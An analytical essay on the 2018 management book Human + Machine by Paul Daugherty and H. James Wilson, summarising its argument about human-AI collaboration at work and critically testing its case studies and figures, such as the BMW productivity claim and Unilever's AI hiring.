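# Human + Machine (2018) by Paul Daugherty and H. James Wilson: its claims, evidence and influence

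## What does Human + Machine say people and AI can do together?

*Human + Machine*, by Paul R. Daugherty and H. James Wilson, is a management book about artificial intelligence (AI) in companies. Harvard Business Review Press published it in March 2018, and an updated edition followed in 2024. Daugherty and Wilson argue that companies gain most from AI when they redesign their processes so that people and machines share the work, and that this sharing creates new kinds of jobs. They wrote for executives, at a time when much of the public discussion of AI and work was about how many jobs machines would destroy.

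Daugherty and Wilson both worked for Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting and technology services companies. In 2018 Daugherty was its chief technology and innovation officer, and Wilson was managing director of information technology and business research at its research arm. Daugherty retired in 2024 after 38 years and now chairs AI advice at the private equity firm TPG, according to Stanford HAI's profile page, *Paul Daugherty*. GovConWire's *Accenture Names Angie Park, Karthik Narain, Bhaskar Ghosh to New Leadership Roles* reported that he would stay on at Accenture as a part-time technology adviser. Wilson was still at Accenture in April 2025, when Marr (2025), in *Human Plus AI*, interviewed him as its global managing director of thought leadership and technology.

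Accenture has a stake in the argument. It holds the book's copyright, and Daugherty told Mitra (2018), in *Thought Leaders in Artificial Intelligence*, that the book grew partly out of hundreds of AI projects for clients. The technology group he later ran had 400,000 employees and more than $40 billion in revenue, according to CXOTalk's *Paul Daugherty*. The book tells executives that piecemeal automation will disappoint them and that they should redesign whole processes, which is work Accenture sells. The company still sells it, and Mitchell (2026), in *Accenture appoints Emma Chalwin as Chief Marketing Officer*, writes of its "AI-driven reinvention pitch". This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from outside the firm. Daugherty and Wilson donated their own royalties to education and retraining in "fusion skills", their name for the skills of working with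 AI.

### Three waves of business change

*Human + Machine* starts its case with a history of three waves of change in business processes. In the first, Henry Ford broke car making into assembly-line steps that managers could measure and standardise. The second began in the 1970s and peaked in the 1990s with business process reengineering, which used desktop computers, databases and software to automate back-office work. The third, which Daugherty and Wilson thought was just beginning, brings adaptive processes. These change with real-time data instead of following steps fixed in advance.

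Human + Machine compares companies' use of AI to the development of maps. The first online maps copied paper ones. Satellite navigation devices then gave directions to a destination, and the app Waze now reroutes drivers during a trip, using the speeds and reports of other people on the road. In this comparison, a company that uses AI only to automate what it already does is still at the stage of the early navigation device.

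The book's central warning is therefore that companies that use machines merely to replace people will see modest gains and then stall, because they have already got most of the efficiency they can from their fixed processes, while those that redesign the work will pull ahead. Daugherty and Wilson still tell executives to automate routine work first and build human-machine teams afterwards. They accept that many factory workers, bookkeepers and bank tellers lost their jobs because of the second wave, but they deny that the third wave will mostly do the same.

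That denial is less clear than it looks. In the book's insurance example, AI collects the data and makes a preliminary analysis of each claim, while human processors handle complex cases and dissatisfied customers. The insurer has automated some tasks and augmented the person who does the rest. Whether it then employs more processors or fewer depends on how many claims come in and how many are complex, which the book doesn't discuss. The book also defines AI as "systems that extend human capability by sensing, comprehending, acting, and learning", which makes augmentation part of the definition before the book has argued for it.

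Accenture was making much the same case in mid-2026. In Nikkei Business' *リスクを取り変革を伴走するAI時代の新しいコンサルティングへ*, a sponsored interview, the head of the firm's AI centre in Japan, Gakuse Hoshina, said that automating existing work barely affects a company's results. By his figures, 42 percent of Japanese companies reach the trial stage with AI and only 24 percent go on to full deployment. This fits the book's claim that the gains from automation stall, but the figures come from a company that sells AI consulting, and a trial that never grows is not quite the same as an automated process whose gains run out. Hoshina was also blunter than the book about people, calling white-collar workers who cannot use AI well the easiest to replace. He thought that Japanese companies had already begun quietly weeding them out.

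### The missing middle

Human + Machine describes a "missing middle" between the work that only people do and the work that only machines do. Daugherty and Wilson list leading, empathising, creating and judging as human-only work, and transacting, iterating, predicting and adapting as machine-only work. The missing middle consists of six activities. People help machines by training, explaining and sustaining them, and machines help people through amplification, interaction and embodiment.

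Daugherty and Wilson call the middle "missing" because almost no one talks about it and few companies work in it. *Start Imagining a Future of Human + Machine*, their summary from April 2018, put the share of companies that had reached the third wave at under 10 percent. UXmatters' *Book Review* (2019) otherwise admired the book but found the name too negative for a positive idea and doubted that it would last, though Wilson was still using it in 2025.

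Human + Machine gives the clothing service Stitch Fix as an example of a company that had human-machine teams from the start. Its algorithms narrow the stock by size, style and brand. One of its more than 2,800 stylists then chooses from what remains, using information that is hard to put in a database, such as the customer's notes and saved pictures. The algorithm is trained on which items the customer keeps or returns, so the stylist's choices also help to improve it.

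The book jacket's promise of "six entirely new types" of hybrid role is a little misleading. Training, explaining and sustaining are jobs that a company could advertise, but amplification, interaction and embodiment are changes to existing jobs. Wilson made the same distinction when he spoke to Marr.

### What people do for machines

Wilson, Daugherty and Nicola Morini-Bianzino set out the three human roles before the book, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create* (2017). That article described the roles as new jobs that were not replacing old ones. The book keeps the labels and several of the examples, and the World Economic Forum's *We often hear that AI will take our jobs* (2023) uses the same three terms.

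Trainers teach AI systems how to do a task, or how to behave more like a person. The best-known example is the "empathy trainer" at Koko, a startup from the MIT Media Lab whose software helped assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa answer people in distress. Alexa had met users' worries with stock phrases, but with Koko it told a user who feared failing an exam that a little anxiety sharpens the mind. Whenever Koko's software replied badly, a human trainer corrected it, and the software learned from the correction. Daugherty and Wilson thought that an empathy trainer might not need a college degree. Other trainers include the personality trainer, who gives a chatbot a character that suits the brand, and the data hygienist, who removes noise and bias from data before a system learns from it.

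Yahoo's sarcasm detector is a weaker example. Yahoo was teaching its language software that people do not always mean what they say, and had an algorithm that caught sarcasm on social media at least 80 percent of the time. The book credits "human trainers" with this work, but the 2017 article credits Yahoo's engineers, which makes the work look more like ordinary software development than a new occupation.

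Explainers act as intermediaries between technical staff and the people affected by a system's decisions. They can use LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) to see which inputs drove a particular prediction. LIME makes small changes to the inputs and measures how the output changes, so it works without access to the system's internals. If hiring software picks a candidate for a research job, LIME can show that education and deep expertise in a narrow field counted in the candidate's favour and that inexperience with teamwork counted against. An "algorithm forensics analyst" runs such checks after something has gone wrong, while an "explainability strategist" works earlier, deciding which kind of AI to use. The strategist may have to choose between a deep-learning system that predicts more accurately and a short list of if-then rules that is far easier to defend to a health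 regulator.

A reader of *Revisiting the Jobs Artificial Intelligence Will Create*, a later MIT Sloan Management Review conversation with Daugherty and Wilson, asked how anyone could explain a system that its own developers do not fully understand. LIME partly answers this by identifying the inputs that mattered to one decision, but it does not show how the system got from them to the result.

Sustainers keep AI systems working as their owners intended. If credit software turns down people from certain districts, the "ethics compliance manager" investigates and gets it changed. An "AI safety engineer" tries to foresee harm a system might do by accident. A "machine relations manager" does for AI systems what a personnel officer does for staff, regularly reviewing how well they work, introducing the good ones to other departments and retiring the bad ones.

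### What machines do for people

Amplification means giving people better insight, often from large amounts of data. The book's main example is the Elbo chair, which designers at the software company Autodesk made with a program called Dreamcatcher. They specified a seat eighteen inches off the floor and a frame that could hold three hundred pounds, and gave the program a cross between two well-known chairs as a starting point. The program then took over the sketching and calculation, generating variations on that design. Futurism's *Creative Computers* describes the designers occasionally picking versions they liked, which the program used to generate more. The finished chair used 18 percent less material than the initial design.

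Interaction covers software, such as Alexa and Siri, that talks with people or on their behalf and can serve many of them at once. The Swedish bank SEB used an assistant named Aida, first as a help desk for 15,000 employees and then as the first contact for a million customers. When Aida can't confidently answer a question, it passes the customer to a human expert and learns from the exchange. Daugherty gave Mitra a different example: a chatbot that listens while a bank's service agent talks to a customer, and reminds the agent of the money-laundering rules. The two examples have different implications for employment, because the chatbot helps an agent do the job better, whereas Aida answers routine questions that an agent would otherwise have answered and gets better at harder ones.

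Embodiment puts AI into machines that share a physical space with workers. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, a worker fits a door panel loosely and a light robot arm presses it into place, a job that used to strain people's wrists. Mercedes-Benz took out some of its large robots and brought people back because customers were ordering more variants of each car than fixed machinery could handle. In Amazon's warehouses, robots carry whole shelves to workers, who pick out the goods and no longer walk miles a day to find them. Daugherty and Wilson add that such help could open factory work to people who had been kept out of it by age or physical condition.

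### Can AI take over the new jobs too?

The philosopher Samir Chopra answered the 2017 article within months in *Will Artificial Intelligence Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates?* He used the article's own examples to argue that nothing in its descriptions of trainers, explainers and sustainers shows that humans have to do the work. A person trains Koko, but Koko then teaches Siri and Alexa, and chatbots can also learn from huge collections of text. LIME already does most of an analysis, he argued, so a better version could finish it and leave the analyst with nothing to do. He took Quixote, a prototype mentioned in the article that learns ethical rules by reading stories, as a sign that people would have less to do in ethics too. He accepted that AI systems need human supervision and maintenance, but claimed that these roles are "diminishing, not increasing" and that a local need for human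 skill today may not last.

Knowing that a machine could do a task doesn't help much in predicting how many people will be doing it in ten years, because each system can need less human training while the number of systems rises. The disagreement is about which changes faster.

On training, there is some evidence for both sides. Chopra was right about the chatbots, since the language models behind today's assistants learn most of their conversation from text, and AI now does part of the correcting too. In "constitutional AI", a method that Anthropic published in December 2022, people write a list of principles, but a model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and a model then judges which of two answers is less harmful.

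Yet the market for human trainers grew. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which was known for supplying data labelled by people. That October, Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI models, said it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. The pay is good, but it does not amount to many jobs. At that rate, $1.5 million covers fewer than 18,000 hours, or a day's work for about 2,200 people.

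These trainers differ somewhat from the ones the book describes. Mercor's contractors include doctors, lawyers and bankers. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 generalist trainers and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. At the low-paid end of the market, Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI through a contractor in 2021 and 2022 took home less than $2 an hour. Few trainers at either end resemble the book's empathy trainer, a company employee with a high school education. All this evidence is at least a year old, and an employer that dismissed 500 trainers at once may well dismiss its specialists too when its models can do their work.

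Explaining has moved further toward Chopra's view than Daugherty and Wilson's recent statements suggest. Wilson told Marr that "explainable machine learning engineers" were becoming vital, and cited research in which factory workers made far fewer mistakes in spotting defective parts when the AI explained its recommendation. But in that example the software provides the explanation on the worker's screen. People build the feature, but no analyst interprets the system's output for the worker. Automated explanation also has limits. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons in an older model respond to, and most of the explanations scored poorly.

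Most companies may never have properly created the sustainer role, which is a different problem and one Chopra did not raise. Wilson told Marr that 98 percent of executives understand that managing AI's risks is important, but that only about 2 percent of the companies his team had looked at practise responsible AI thoroughly. He also said that most companies still lack job designs that connect people and machines. That is a poor result seven years after Human + Machine told every company to develop these roles, and the figures come from Wilson, who co-wrote the book.

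Daugherty and Wilson could reply in several ways. Their book already accepts that AI will help to police AI, but after discussing Quixote it concludes that human ethics compliance managers will still have to oversee such systems. It also says that companies can outsource training or spread it over a crowd, which is close to what happened. It presents its job titles as a starting point, so the idea need not fail if one title disappears. They could add that much training will happen inside ordinary jobs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creating the Symbiotic AI Workforce of the Future* describes an experiment at Accenture's Dublin innovation hub that tested how existing workers would take to training an AI system.

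Daugherty and Wilson's best reply is probably that someone has to be accountable for what machines decide. They ask companies to state which decisions they delegate to machines, which need a person, and who answers for each. Better models would not remove the need for accountability, because a customer who has been refused a loan, or a court, will still want to hold someone responsible. This is a stronger reason to expect companies to keep sustainers than trainers, though a weaker reason to expect them to keep many sustainers. Joseph Psotka, commenting under the 2017 article, noted that it didn't estimate how many new jobs there would be. He guessed that the three categories would provide a million jobs in total, while some 31 million would disappear from transport, retail and services within fifteen years. The book's chapter on the three roles gives no estimate either.

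## What does the book tell companies and workers to do?

Daugherty and Wilson sum up their advice in the acronym MELDS, for mindset, experimentation, leadership, data and skills. The first four principles are for executives. The fifth is a set of eight "fusion skills" for people who work with AI, although some of these are also decisions for executives. The principles come from companies that Daugherty and Wilson judged to be ahead with AI, and they write that following the first four separates successful redesigns from failed ones. They don't say how many companies with failed redesigns had followed the same principles, so MELDS is better read as a description of what admired companies were doing around 2017 than as tested advice.

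### Mindset

A manager with the right mindset starts from the whole process and asks how people and machines could share it. In their April 2018 summary, Daugherty and Wilson tell managers to first stop looking at single steps as candidates for automation, treating a process as a fixed procedure to keep within statistical limits, and assuming that machines are there to replace people. Managers then follow a three-step method.

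The first step, "discover and describe", is to find a "pain point" and describe a process that would remove it. The pain point may be internal, such as a personnel department that takes far too long to fill jobs, or external, such as an insurer that requires patients to send several forms before a procedure. The second step, "co-create", is to design the new process with the people who will work in it. The third, "scale and sustain", is to extend a successful pilot and keep improving it.

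Audi of America's repair robot is the book's fullest example. Mechanics at more than 290 dealerships made about 8,000 calls a month to the company's technical help line. Experts solved most problems by phone, but about 6 percent needed a visit, and the customer had to wait while an expert travelled for between two hours and two days. According to Innovation Leader's *Why Audi of America Is Hiring Robotic Repair Advisors*, Audi's technical support team found from the call data that dealers gave the best feedback when an expert worked with the local technician.

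Audi responded with a wheeled stand about four feet tall that holds a screen, a microphone and several cameras. An expert at the company's technical centre drives it around the dealership by remote control and looks under the hood with the mechanic. Daugherty and Wilson credit the design to experts, mechanics and AI technologists working together. During the pilot, Audi changed its standard protocols in response to technicians' comments. In *A Robot May Soon Fix Your Car* (Korosec, 2016), one mechanic in Atlanta said he had not been sure at first how helpful the device would be.

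The pilot began in June 2014, at 18 dealerships according to the authors' summary and 68 according to the book. The smaller figure is almost certainly right, since motors.mega.mu's *Audi to Use This Telepresence Robot to Fix Cars* (2014) gave about 18 at the time. The larger figure may be a later count, because Automotive News' *The ART of car diagnosis reaches new level at Audi* (2015) reported around 60 robots in the field by May 2015. Audi planned to have the robots in all its US dealerships by the end of 2016.

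Audi (2014) promised faster and more accurate service when it launched the robot. Daugherty and Wilson call the pilot a success, but they don't say how many visits it prevented or how much sooner customers got their cars back. Across 290 dealerships, 480 visits a month is fewer than two each, so a robot at every dealership would have to recover much of its cost by helping with problems that experts were already solving by phone. The example would also work almost as well without AI. Audi redesigned the work around a real problem, but what it built was mostly a very good video link. The book mentions AI "behind the scenes" in that link, but the expert steers the robot and makes the diagnosis.

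### Experimentation

Daugherty and Wilson advise managers to run small tests in their company's own processes, because they think companies can no longer succeed by copying an industry leader's best practice. They recommend setting clear objectives, tolerating some mistakes, and working in a cycle of building a rough version, measuring what happens and learning from it.

Amazon did this with Amazon Go, a Seattle shop where cameras and sensors record what customers take and charge their accounts without a checkout. It let its own employees shop there first, since they were used to unfinished products and would tolerate faults. During the trial, the cameras had trouble tracking loose fruit and could fail to recognise a shopper who pulled a hat low or put on a scarf. Amazon had people check the video while it improved the system, and opened the shop to the public in January 2018.

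The book's farming example shows how much a product can change during development. A large agricultural company planned an application to predict crop yields. After more research and observation, it learned that farmers more urgently needed specific, up-to-date advice on what to grow, where to grow it and how much nitrogen to put in the soil. The company built an application to give that advice instead, tested it on about 1,000 fields, and used the data to improve the algorithms.

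The farmers were happy with their yields, which Daugherty and Wilson call promising. But the book mentions no comparison fields where farmers went without the advice, so good weather could also explain the yields. The book also gives no rule for when to end an experiment. The chapter quotes Jeff Bezos as saying that he has made "billions of dollars of failures" at Amazon. His point was that a company that keeps experimenting never has to bet everything on one idea, but a manager with a smaller budget still has to decide when to end a disappointing pilot.

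### Leadership and responsible AI

Leadership in MELDS mostly means responsible AI, or deploying AI with attention to its ethical, legal and social effects. The advice covers both systems that cause harm and employees who refuse to use systems that might help them.

The sustainers' job includes setting guardrails, which are limits on what a system can do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay lacked good ones in 2016, when Twitter users taught it within hours to post racist and sexist messages. Daugherty and Wilson suggest that keyword and content filters, or a program that monitored the tone of Tay's messages, could have offered some protection.

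For "human checkpoints," the book advises companies to give staff a dashboard that shows what the machine is doing, with an explainer helping to choose what goes on it. This is weaker than the term suggests, because it does not require a person to approve the machine's decisions. In a survey the book cites, 92 percent of automation technologists did not fully trust robots, and 76 percent thought a display of this kind was the best remedy. A dashboard may help someone notice a problem, but that person also needs the time and authority to stop the process.

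The book gives more practical advice about blame. The ethnographer Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. Elish once took a ride-hailing car to Miami airport, and the map app sent the driver, who was new to the service, to a place twenty minutes from the terminal. He had to cancel his next job and drive her to the terminal for free, and the app gave them little recourse except to rate each other. Daugherty and Wilson recommend letting workers second-guess the algorithm and letting people rate it as they rate the driver. They also tell managers to keep looking for places where someone is responsible for a result they can't control.

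The book's legal advice is that managers should keep talking to their compliance department, because a system that adapts can respond in ways that existing risk procedures did not foresee. Its psychological advice is mainly about "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. One hospital installed software for assigning beds and expected a gain of 10 to 15 percent, but saw no improvement. A nurse who had worked with the same doctors for years was relying on experience and ignoring the software's recommendations. Managers responded by explaining the software's choices and giving staff some say in them.

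Bill Ruh, who ran General Electric's software business, told Daugherty and Wilson this story. They don't report whether the hospital then filled more beds, and the nurse may have been right. They warn against trusting every system equally, but most of their psychological advice is about raising trust. They say much less about how staff could find out whether a system deserves it.

### Data

The fourth principle is to treat data as a supply chain. A company that uses AI should plan how it captures, cleans, combines and stores data, just as a manufacturer plans how parts reach the assembly line. It should not leave each department with its own collection. Daugherty and Wilson estimate that people who train AI applications spend about 90 percent of their time preparing data. They suggest appointing a "data supply-chain officer" to oversee the whole chain.

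*Human + Machine* advises managers to start with a small, well-defined problem and then add sources of data. A grocery chain studying a month of sales might add the weather and local news to its own records. The data people need most often should be the quickest to reach. Facebook found that 8 percent of its photos accounted for 82 percent of its traffic, so it kept popular photos on fast servers and moved the others to slower ones that used less energy. Ducati's racing team put up to 100 sensors on its motorcycles and used the data to predict how a bike would perform on different tracks, which let its engineers learn more from fewer test sessions.

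The book's example of starting small is less encouraging. Tempo was an iPhone calendar that gathered information about the user's events. The article the book cites for it reported in May 2015 that Salesforce had bought Tempo and would close the app the next month. The advice may still be sound, but the example gives a manager little idea of what a small start leads to. Adding more data also won't correct bias in the data. Daugherty and Wilson want explainers and sustainers to look for bias, and they cite software for predicting reoffending that was biased against black defendants.

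### The eight fusion skills

None of the eight fusion skills requires programming, and Accenture still advertises all eight with the 2024 edition. Daugherty and Wilson group them by whether they help people improve machines, machines improve people, or both. This grouping matters less to a reader deciding what to practise than who can act on each skill.

| Fusion skill | Meaning | Example | Who can act on it |
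|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent interrogation | Asking an AI system questions that get useful answers | A shop manager asks pricing software how a dearer Advil would affect Tylenol | Worker |
| Judgment integration | Deciding what to do when a system is unsure or lacks context | A Shell worker watches an inspection robot's video and judges the risks | Worker |
| Bot-based empowerment | Using software agents to get more done | A freelancer has bots arrange meetings and share the minutes | Worker |
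| Holistic melding | Knowing how a machine behaves so well that it feels like part of you | A surgeon operates inside an eye with a robot and a joystick | Worker |
| Reciprocal apprenticing | Teaching an AI system on the job while learning to work with it | Staff answer what the assistant Amelia can't, and it learns from watching them | Both |
| Rehumanizing time | Spending the time that AI saves on work that needs people | A doctor talks to patients while software takes the notes | Management |
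| Responsible normalizing | Shaping how staff and the public see AI | Audi advertises "piloted driving" as a partnership with the driver | Management |
| Relentless reimagining | Redesigning processes and business models from scratch | Capital One sets up a centre to rethink its customer service | Management |

Human + Machine illustrates the skill of questioning software with the example of Steve Schnur, who ran retail operations at a resort and used software from Revionics to price about 7,000 items. He asked what would happen to Tylenol if he raised the price of Advil, a rival painkiller, and the system could show that Tylenol sales had risen the last time Advil went up by 25 cents. A careful user would then ask what else was different that week, because a busy weekend could also have raised Tylenol sales. Daugherty and Wilson say the skill includes recognising a doubtful answer, but they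 offer no way to tell whether a worker has it.

Human + Machine illustrates judgment integration with Shell's robot Sensabot, which inspects equipment at a remote site in Kazakhstan. This is an odd example, because a person operates the robot from a distance and judges the hazards, leaving little machine judgment to correct. It is harder to overrule a system that is usually right. At Capital One, Adam Wenchel's team compared new models with earlier versions and with simple rules, and encouraged employees to object when they were uneasy about how an accurate model got its results.

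A clerk or a nurse cannot simply decide to rehumanize their own time. Daugherty and Wilson accept that if executives go on thinking as before, doctors with better software will just see more patients. Accenture's *Advancing Missing Middle Skills for Human–AI Collaboration* describes a financial technology company whose managers chose to give simple customer calls to an AI agent. They told employees one to two years ahead, let some of them go, and offered the rest a chance to learn to handle harder cases. In the same paper, 48 percent of workers named lack of time, which employers also control, as one of the biggest barriers to learning new skills.

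Responsible normalizing is hardly a skill. It includes "public relations acumen", which a company can use to make people comfortable with a system that ought to worry them. In their account for Ivey Business Journal, Daugherty and Wilson put it under the heading "Anticipating Unintended Consequences", which is a different and more useful task. Reciprocal apprenticing depends on both worker and employer. An employee can teach a system well or badly, but management decides whether to tell employees that it is learning from them, and Daugherty and Wilson warn that secrecy will breed distrust. Their discussion of the skill leaves out what employees should get in return for training a system that may take over part of their job.

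### Three skills for generative AI

In *Embracing Gen AI at Work*, Wilson and Daugherty (2024) chose three of the book's eight fusion skills for people who use generative AI: intelligent interrogation, judgment integration and reciprocal apprenticing. An individual can practise all three, and the advice is much more specific than the book's.

With a language model, intelligent interrogation means writing better prompts. The simplest technique is to add "Let's think step by step", which makes the model write out its working so that the user can check it. Wilson and Daugherty write that the phrase can more than triple accuracy across a range of tasks. The tip dated quickly because in September 2024, the month the article appeared, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps without being asked. Such models are now standard. Their advice for open-ended questions has lasted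 better. They suggest asking the model for several possible answers, with a probability and the arguments for and against each.

Judgment integration begins before the model answers. The user decides whether the question needs current or authoritative information and, if so, uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model. The user should enter confidential data only into models the company has approved, and should avoid loaded questions, such as asking how yesterday's quarterly report shows that a company is ready for five years of growth. When one step of an answer looks wrong, repeating the prompt can make things worse, so the authors suggest having a second model redo that step and giving the result to the first.

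Wilson and Daugherty measure this skill by the reliability, accuracy and explainability of the AI's output. This is the closest they come to a test of success, but they set no threshold, and a careless user would score higher by switching to a better model. Checking that a person was involved isn't enough either. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a complex business problem. The researchers found three very different ways of working that could all pass for keeping a "human in the loop", but they affected performance and the consultants' skills differently.

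Reciprocal apprenticing has changed the most since 2018. Amelia learned by watching staff at work, whereas the user of a language model puts company data, examples and instructions into the prompt. A sales manager might supply past sales, then customers' budgets, then marketing reports, and ask a new question about demand each time. Wilson and Daugherty call this training, but it doesn't alter the model. Unless the company saves the material or the tool has a memory, only the user carries what was learned into the next conversation.

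The article mentions agents, which carry out a series of actions toward a goal, only as the next thing to learn about. Agents now do long pieces of work on their own, which changes how people use the three skills. Interrogation mostly means setting the goal and limits at the start and asking for evidence at the end. Judgment has to come earlier, because an agent may send an email or change a file before anyone reads its reasoning. Someone must therefore decide in advance which actions need approval. Apprenticing means writing standing instructions that the agent uses on every job. Approval rules and standing instructions are usually company policy, so much of the work goes back to management.

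The book told companies to make investing in people a core part of their AI strategy. In a 2024 survey of 7,000 professionals by Wilson and Daugherty, 94 percent said they were ready to learn to work with generative AI, but only 5 percent said their employers were actively training staff on a significant scale. That year, Wilson and Daugherty told many workers to seek training on their own and suggested online courses from several providers, including Udacity, which Accenture had recently bought.

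## Do the book's figures and case studies hold up?

Most of the general claims in *Human + Machine* rest on Accenture's own research, which Daugherty and Wilson describe in their April 2018 essay as a survey of 1,090 companies and an analysis of 450 case studies. The total, 1,540, is presumably the source of the "1,500 organizations" on the book's jacket, although one reviewer counted the 450 cases as part of the 1,500. The book's introduction refers to more than 1,500 "practitioners", but the chapter on new jobs refers to more than 1,500 companies. In an early review, Wladawsky-Berger (2018) took the number to mean practitioners.

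The confusion affects one of the book's main findings, that about 9 percent of the sample had reached the third wave. Cases picked for their interest can't yield a meaningful percentage, so the figure probably comes from the survey, where it would represent about 98 companies. All the companies in the sample were already using or testing AI, so the share among companies in general must have been lower. The 9 percent figure also depended on Daugherty and Wilson's judgment. Many companies believed they had reached the third wave, but Daugherty and Wilson thought these companies had only relabeled older data projects as AI.

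Another consulting firm, BCG (2020), later found a similar number, with 1 in 10 companies getting significant financial benefits from AI. A co-author of its report, Shervin Khodabandeh, attributed their success to systems in which people and AI learn from each other. This gives Daugherty and Wilson some support, but BCG counted companies that made money from AI rather than companies that had redesigned their work, and it sells much the same advice as Accenture.

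Case studies can show that something is possible and give managers ideas, but they can't show how often an approach works when the researchers choose the successes, take most of the results from the companies themselves and have no similar company without AI for comparison. The companies in the book also had reasons to like how it presented them. Its opening pages include praise from the heads of five businesses that Daugherty and Wilson use as examples: Microsoft, Salesforce, Walmart, General Electric's software business and IPsoft, which makes the assistant Amelia. Accenture also had a commercial interest in a favorable portrayal.

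### Two to six times better

Wilson stated the headline result in interviews. He told Knowledge at Wharton that companies that focus on collaboration get outcomes "two to more than six times better" than those that focus on people or machines alone. He gave a range of two to six times to NCMM, a research centre for mid-sized companies. He did not explain in either interview what he meant by "better".

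The range of two to six very likely comes from a comparison of companies in "Collaborative Intelligence", an article that Wilson and Daugherty published in July 2018 and that Harvard Business Review's *On AI, Analytics, and the New Machine Age* reprints. They surveyed 1,075 companies in 12 industries and counted how many of five principles, roughly those of MELDS, each had adopted. Companies that had adopted more reported better results from their AI projects, in speed, cost savings, revenue or other operational measures.

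The survey is better evidence for MELDS than the book's chapters on it, because it includes companies that did not follow the principles. But it puts very different results on one scale. Answering complaints six times faster is not equivalent to earning six times the revenue, and may not even please customers. The survey also can't show whether the principles caused the results. Well-run companies may both adopt fashionable principles and do well with AI for other reasons. Managers whose project went well are also more likely to say that they had the right mindset and leadership, a bias that the management scholar Phil Rosenzweig called the halo effect.

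Daugherty and Wilson promise far more than this in the book, where they say collaboration brings "orders-of-magnitude increases in business performance". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and even the top of Wilson's range is below that.

Few of the book's own measured examples come close either. Technicians wiring a wind turbine's control box did 34 percent better with instructions shown in smart glasses than with a paper manual. Boeing gained 25 percent with similar glasses, and other cases averaged 32 percent. These would be very good results for a factory, but Daugherty and Wilson took them from a press release in which Upskill, the software's maker, announced an investment by Boeing and General Electric.

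The larger multiples in the book are mostly for speed. Software from GNS Healthcare took three months to reproduce a two-year study of harmful drug combinations in older patients, making it eight times faster. But finding a known result is easier than finding a new one, and the example doesn't show how many false leads the software would produce on a question without a known answer.

### The BMW figure

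Daugherty and Wilson write that MIT researchers, in a study with BMW, found human-robot teams in the car plant "about 85 percent more productive" than people or robots alone. This is wrong, probably because they misread the source they cite, MIT Technology Review's *How Human-Robot Teamwork Will Upend Manufacturing* (2014). The article reports that Julie Shah, an MIT roboticist, had shown that such teams can be more productive than people or robots alone, and that cooperation cut human idle time by 85 percent in her experiments. It gives no productivity figure for BMW, which it mentions because the company was developing its next robots with Shah's lab.

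The number almost certainly comes from a laboratory experiment in *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System* (Shah, Wiken and colleagues, 2011). People assembled structures from building blocks with the help of a mobile robot. In one condition, the person told the robot what to do at each step. In the other, a program called Chaski chose and timed the robot's actions to keep the person from waiting, and the person's idle time fell by 85 percent. The experiment therefore compared two ways of running a human-robot team and did not test a team against a person working alone.

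Idle time and productivity are also different quantities. If a worker is idle for 20 minutes in every 100, cutting that by 85 percent saves 17 minutes, so working time rises from 80 minutes to 97, a gain of about 21 percent. For a worker who is idle for a share *i* of the time, working time grows by 0.85 × *i* / (1 − *i*) of its original amount. The gain reaches 85 percent only if workers are idle at least half the time, and a car maker would have noticed that much idleness on its assembly line before it brought in robots.

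Even the 21 percent holds only if every minute saved turns into output. In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Collaboration Models for Fluent Operations in Industrial Tasks* (2017), Sayfeld, Peretz and colleagues had 80 engineering students do an assembly task with a robot arm. When the robot adapted to the student, total idle time was 60 percent lower than with robots that followed a timer or a sensor, but total assembly time was only 7 percent lower. At that rate a team would finish about 7.5 percent more products in an hour.

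Wilson kept using the 85 percent figure but described it slightly differently. In the Wharton interview, he attributed the finding to BMW and said the comparison was with the company's old assembly line. Newcomb (2021) reported that he repeated the figure at a Fortune conference, three years after the book came out. Intelligent CIO Europe, a trade magazine, presented it as an MIT finding about teams working for BMW.

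BMW had good reasons to use these robots that were unrelated to an 85 percent gain. In *BMW Group Harnesses Potential of Innovative Automation and Flexible Assistance Systems*, a company press release, Schillmoeller reports more than 40 lightweight robots in BMW's plants, with 60 planned by the middle of the year. They lift gears weighing up to 5.5 kilos and spread adhesive evenly on windows. The release emphasises precision, flexibility and reduced strain on workers, and gives no productivity figure. The robots on the door line in South Carolina were rather slow. MIT Technology Review noted that an ordinary industrial robot could have done the job much faster, but it would have been dangerous to stand next to and hard to fit into a line staffed by people.

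### Unilever's video interviews

Unilever, the consumer-goods company, used AI for the early rounds of hiring. Candidates played online games and recorded a video interview, and software analysed their speech and body language. Those who passed were interviewed by people, who made the final decision. According to Daugherty and Wilson's essay, the average time to hire someone fell from four months to four weeks. Recruiters spent 75 percent less time reviewing applications even though the number of applications doubled, so they spent about 87 percent less time on each one.

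Those savings are large, but they mostly reflect how much less reviewing the recruiters did. They don't show whether Unilever hired better people or rejected good candidates a recruiter would have noticed. Unilever also hired its most diverse class to date. Wilson told NCMM that a consumer-products company, evidently Unilever, had tripled the number of schools it recruited from, and that change alone could explain much of the diversity.

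HireVue, which supplied the system's video interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis in its assessments. An American privacy group had complained about it to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. HireVue's own research had also found that for most jobs, visual data predicted later performance much less well than the candidate's words did. The company kept the recorded interviews and the language analysis.

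This weakens the book's example more than a supplier going out of business would. Unilever's process was fast whether or not the facial analysis worked, so its speed could not have shown that one of its measurements was nearly useless. The rest of the process may well have been sound. Somebody needed to ask what the software was measuring, and Daugherty and Wilson's own advice about explainers and sustainers would have helped with that.

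### Stitch Fix and Amazon Go

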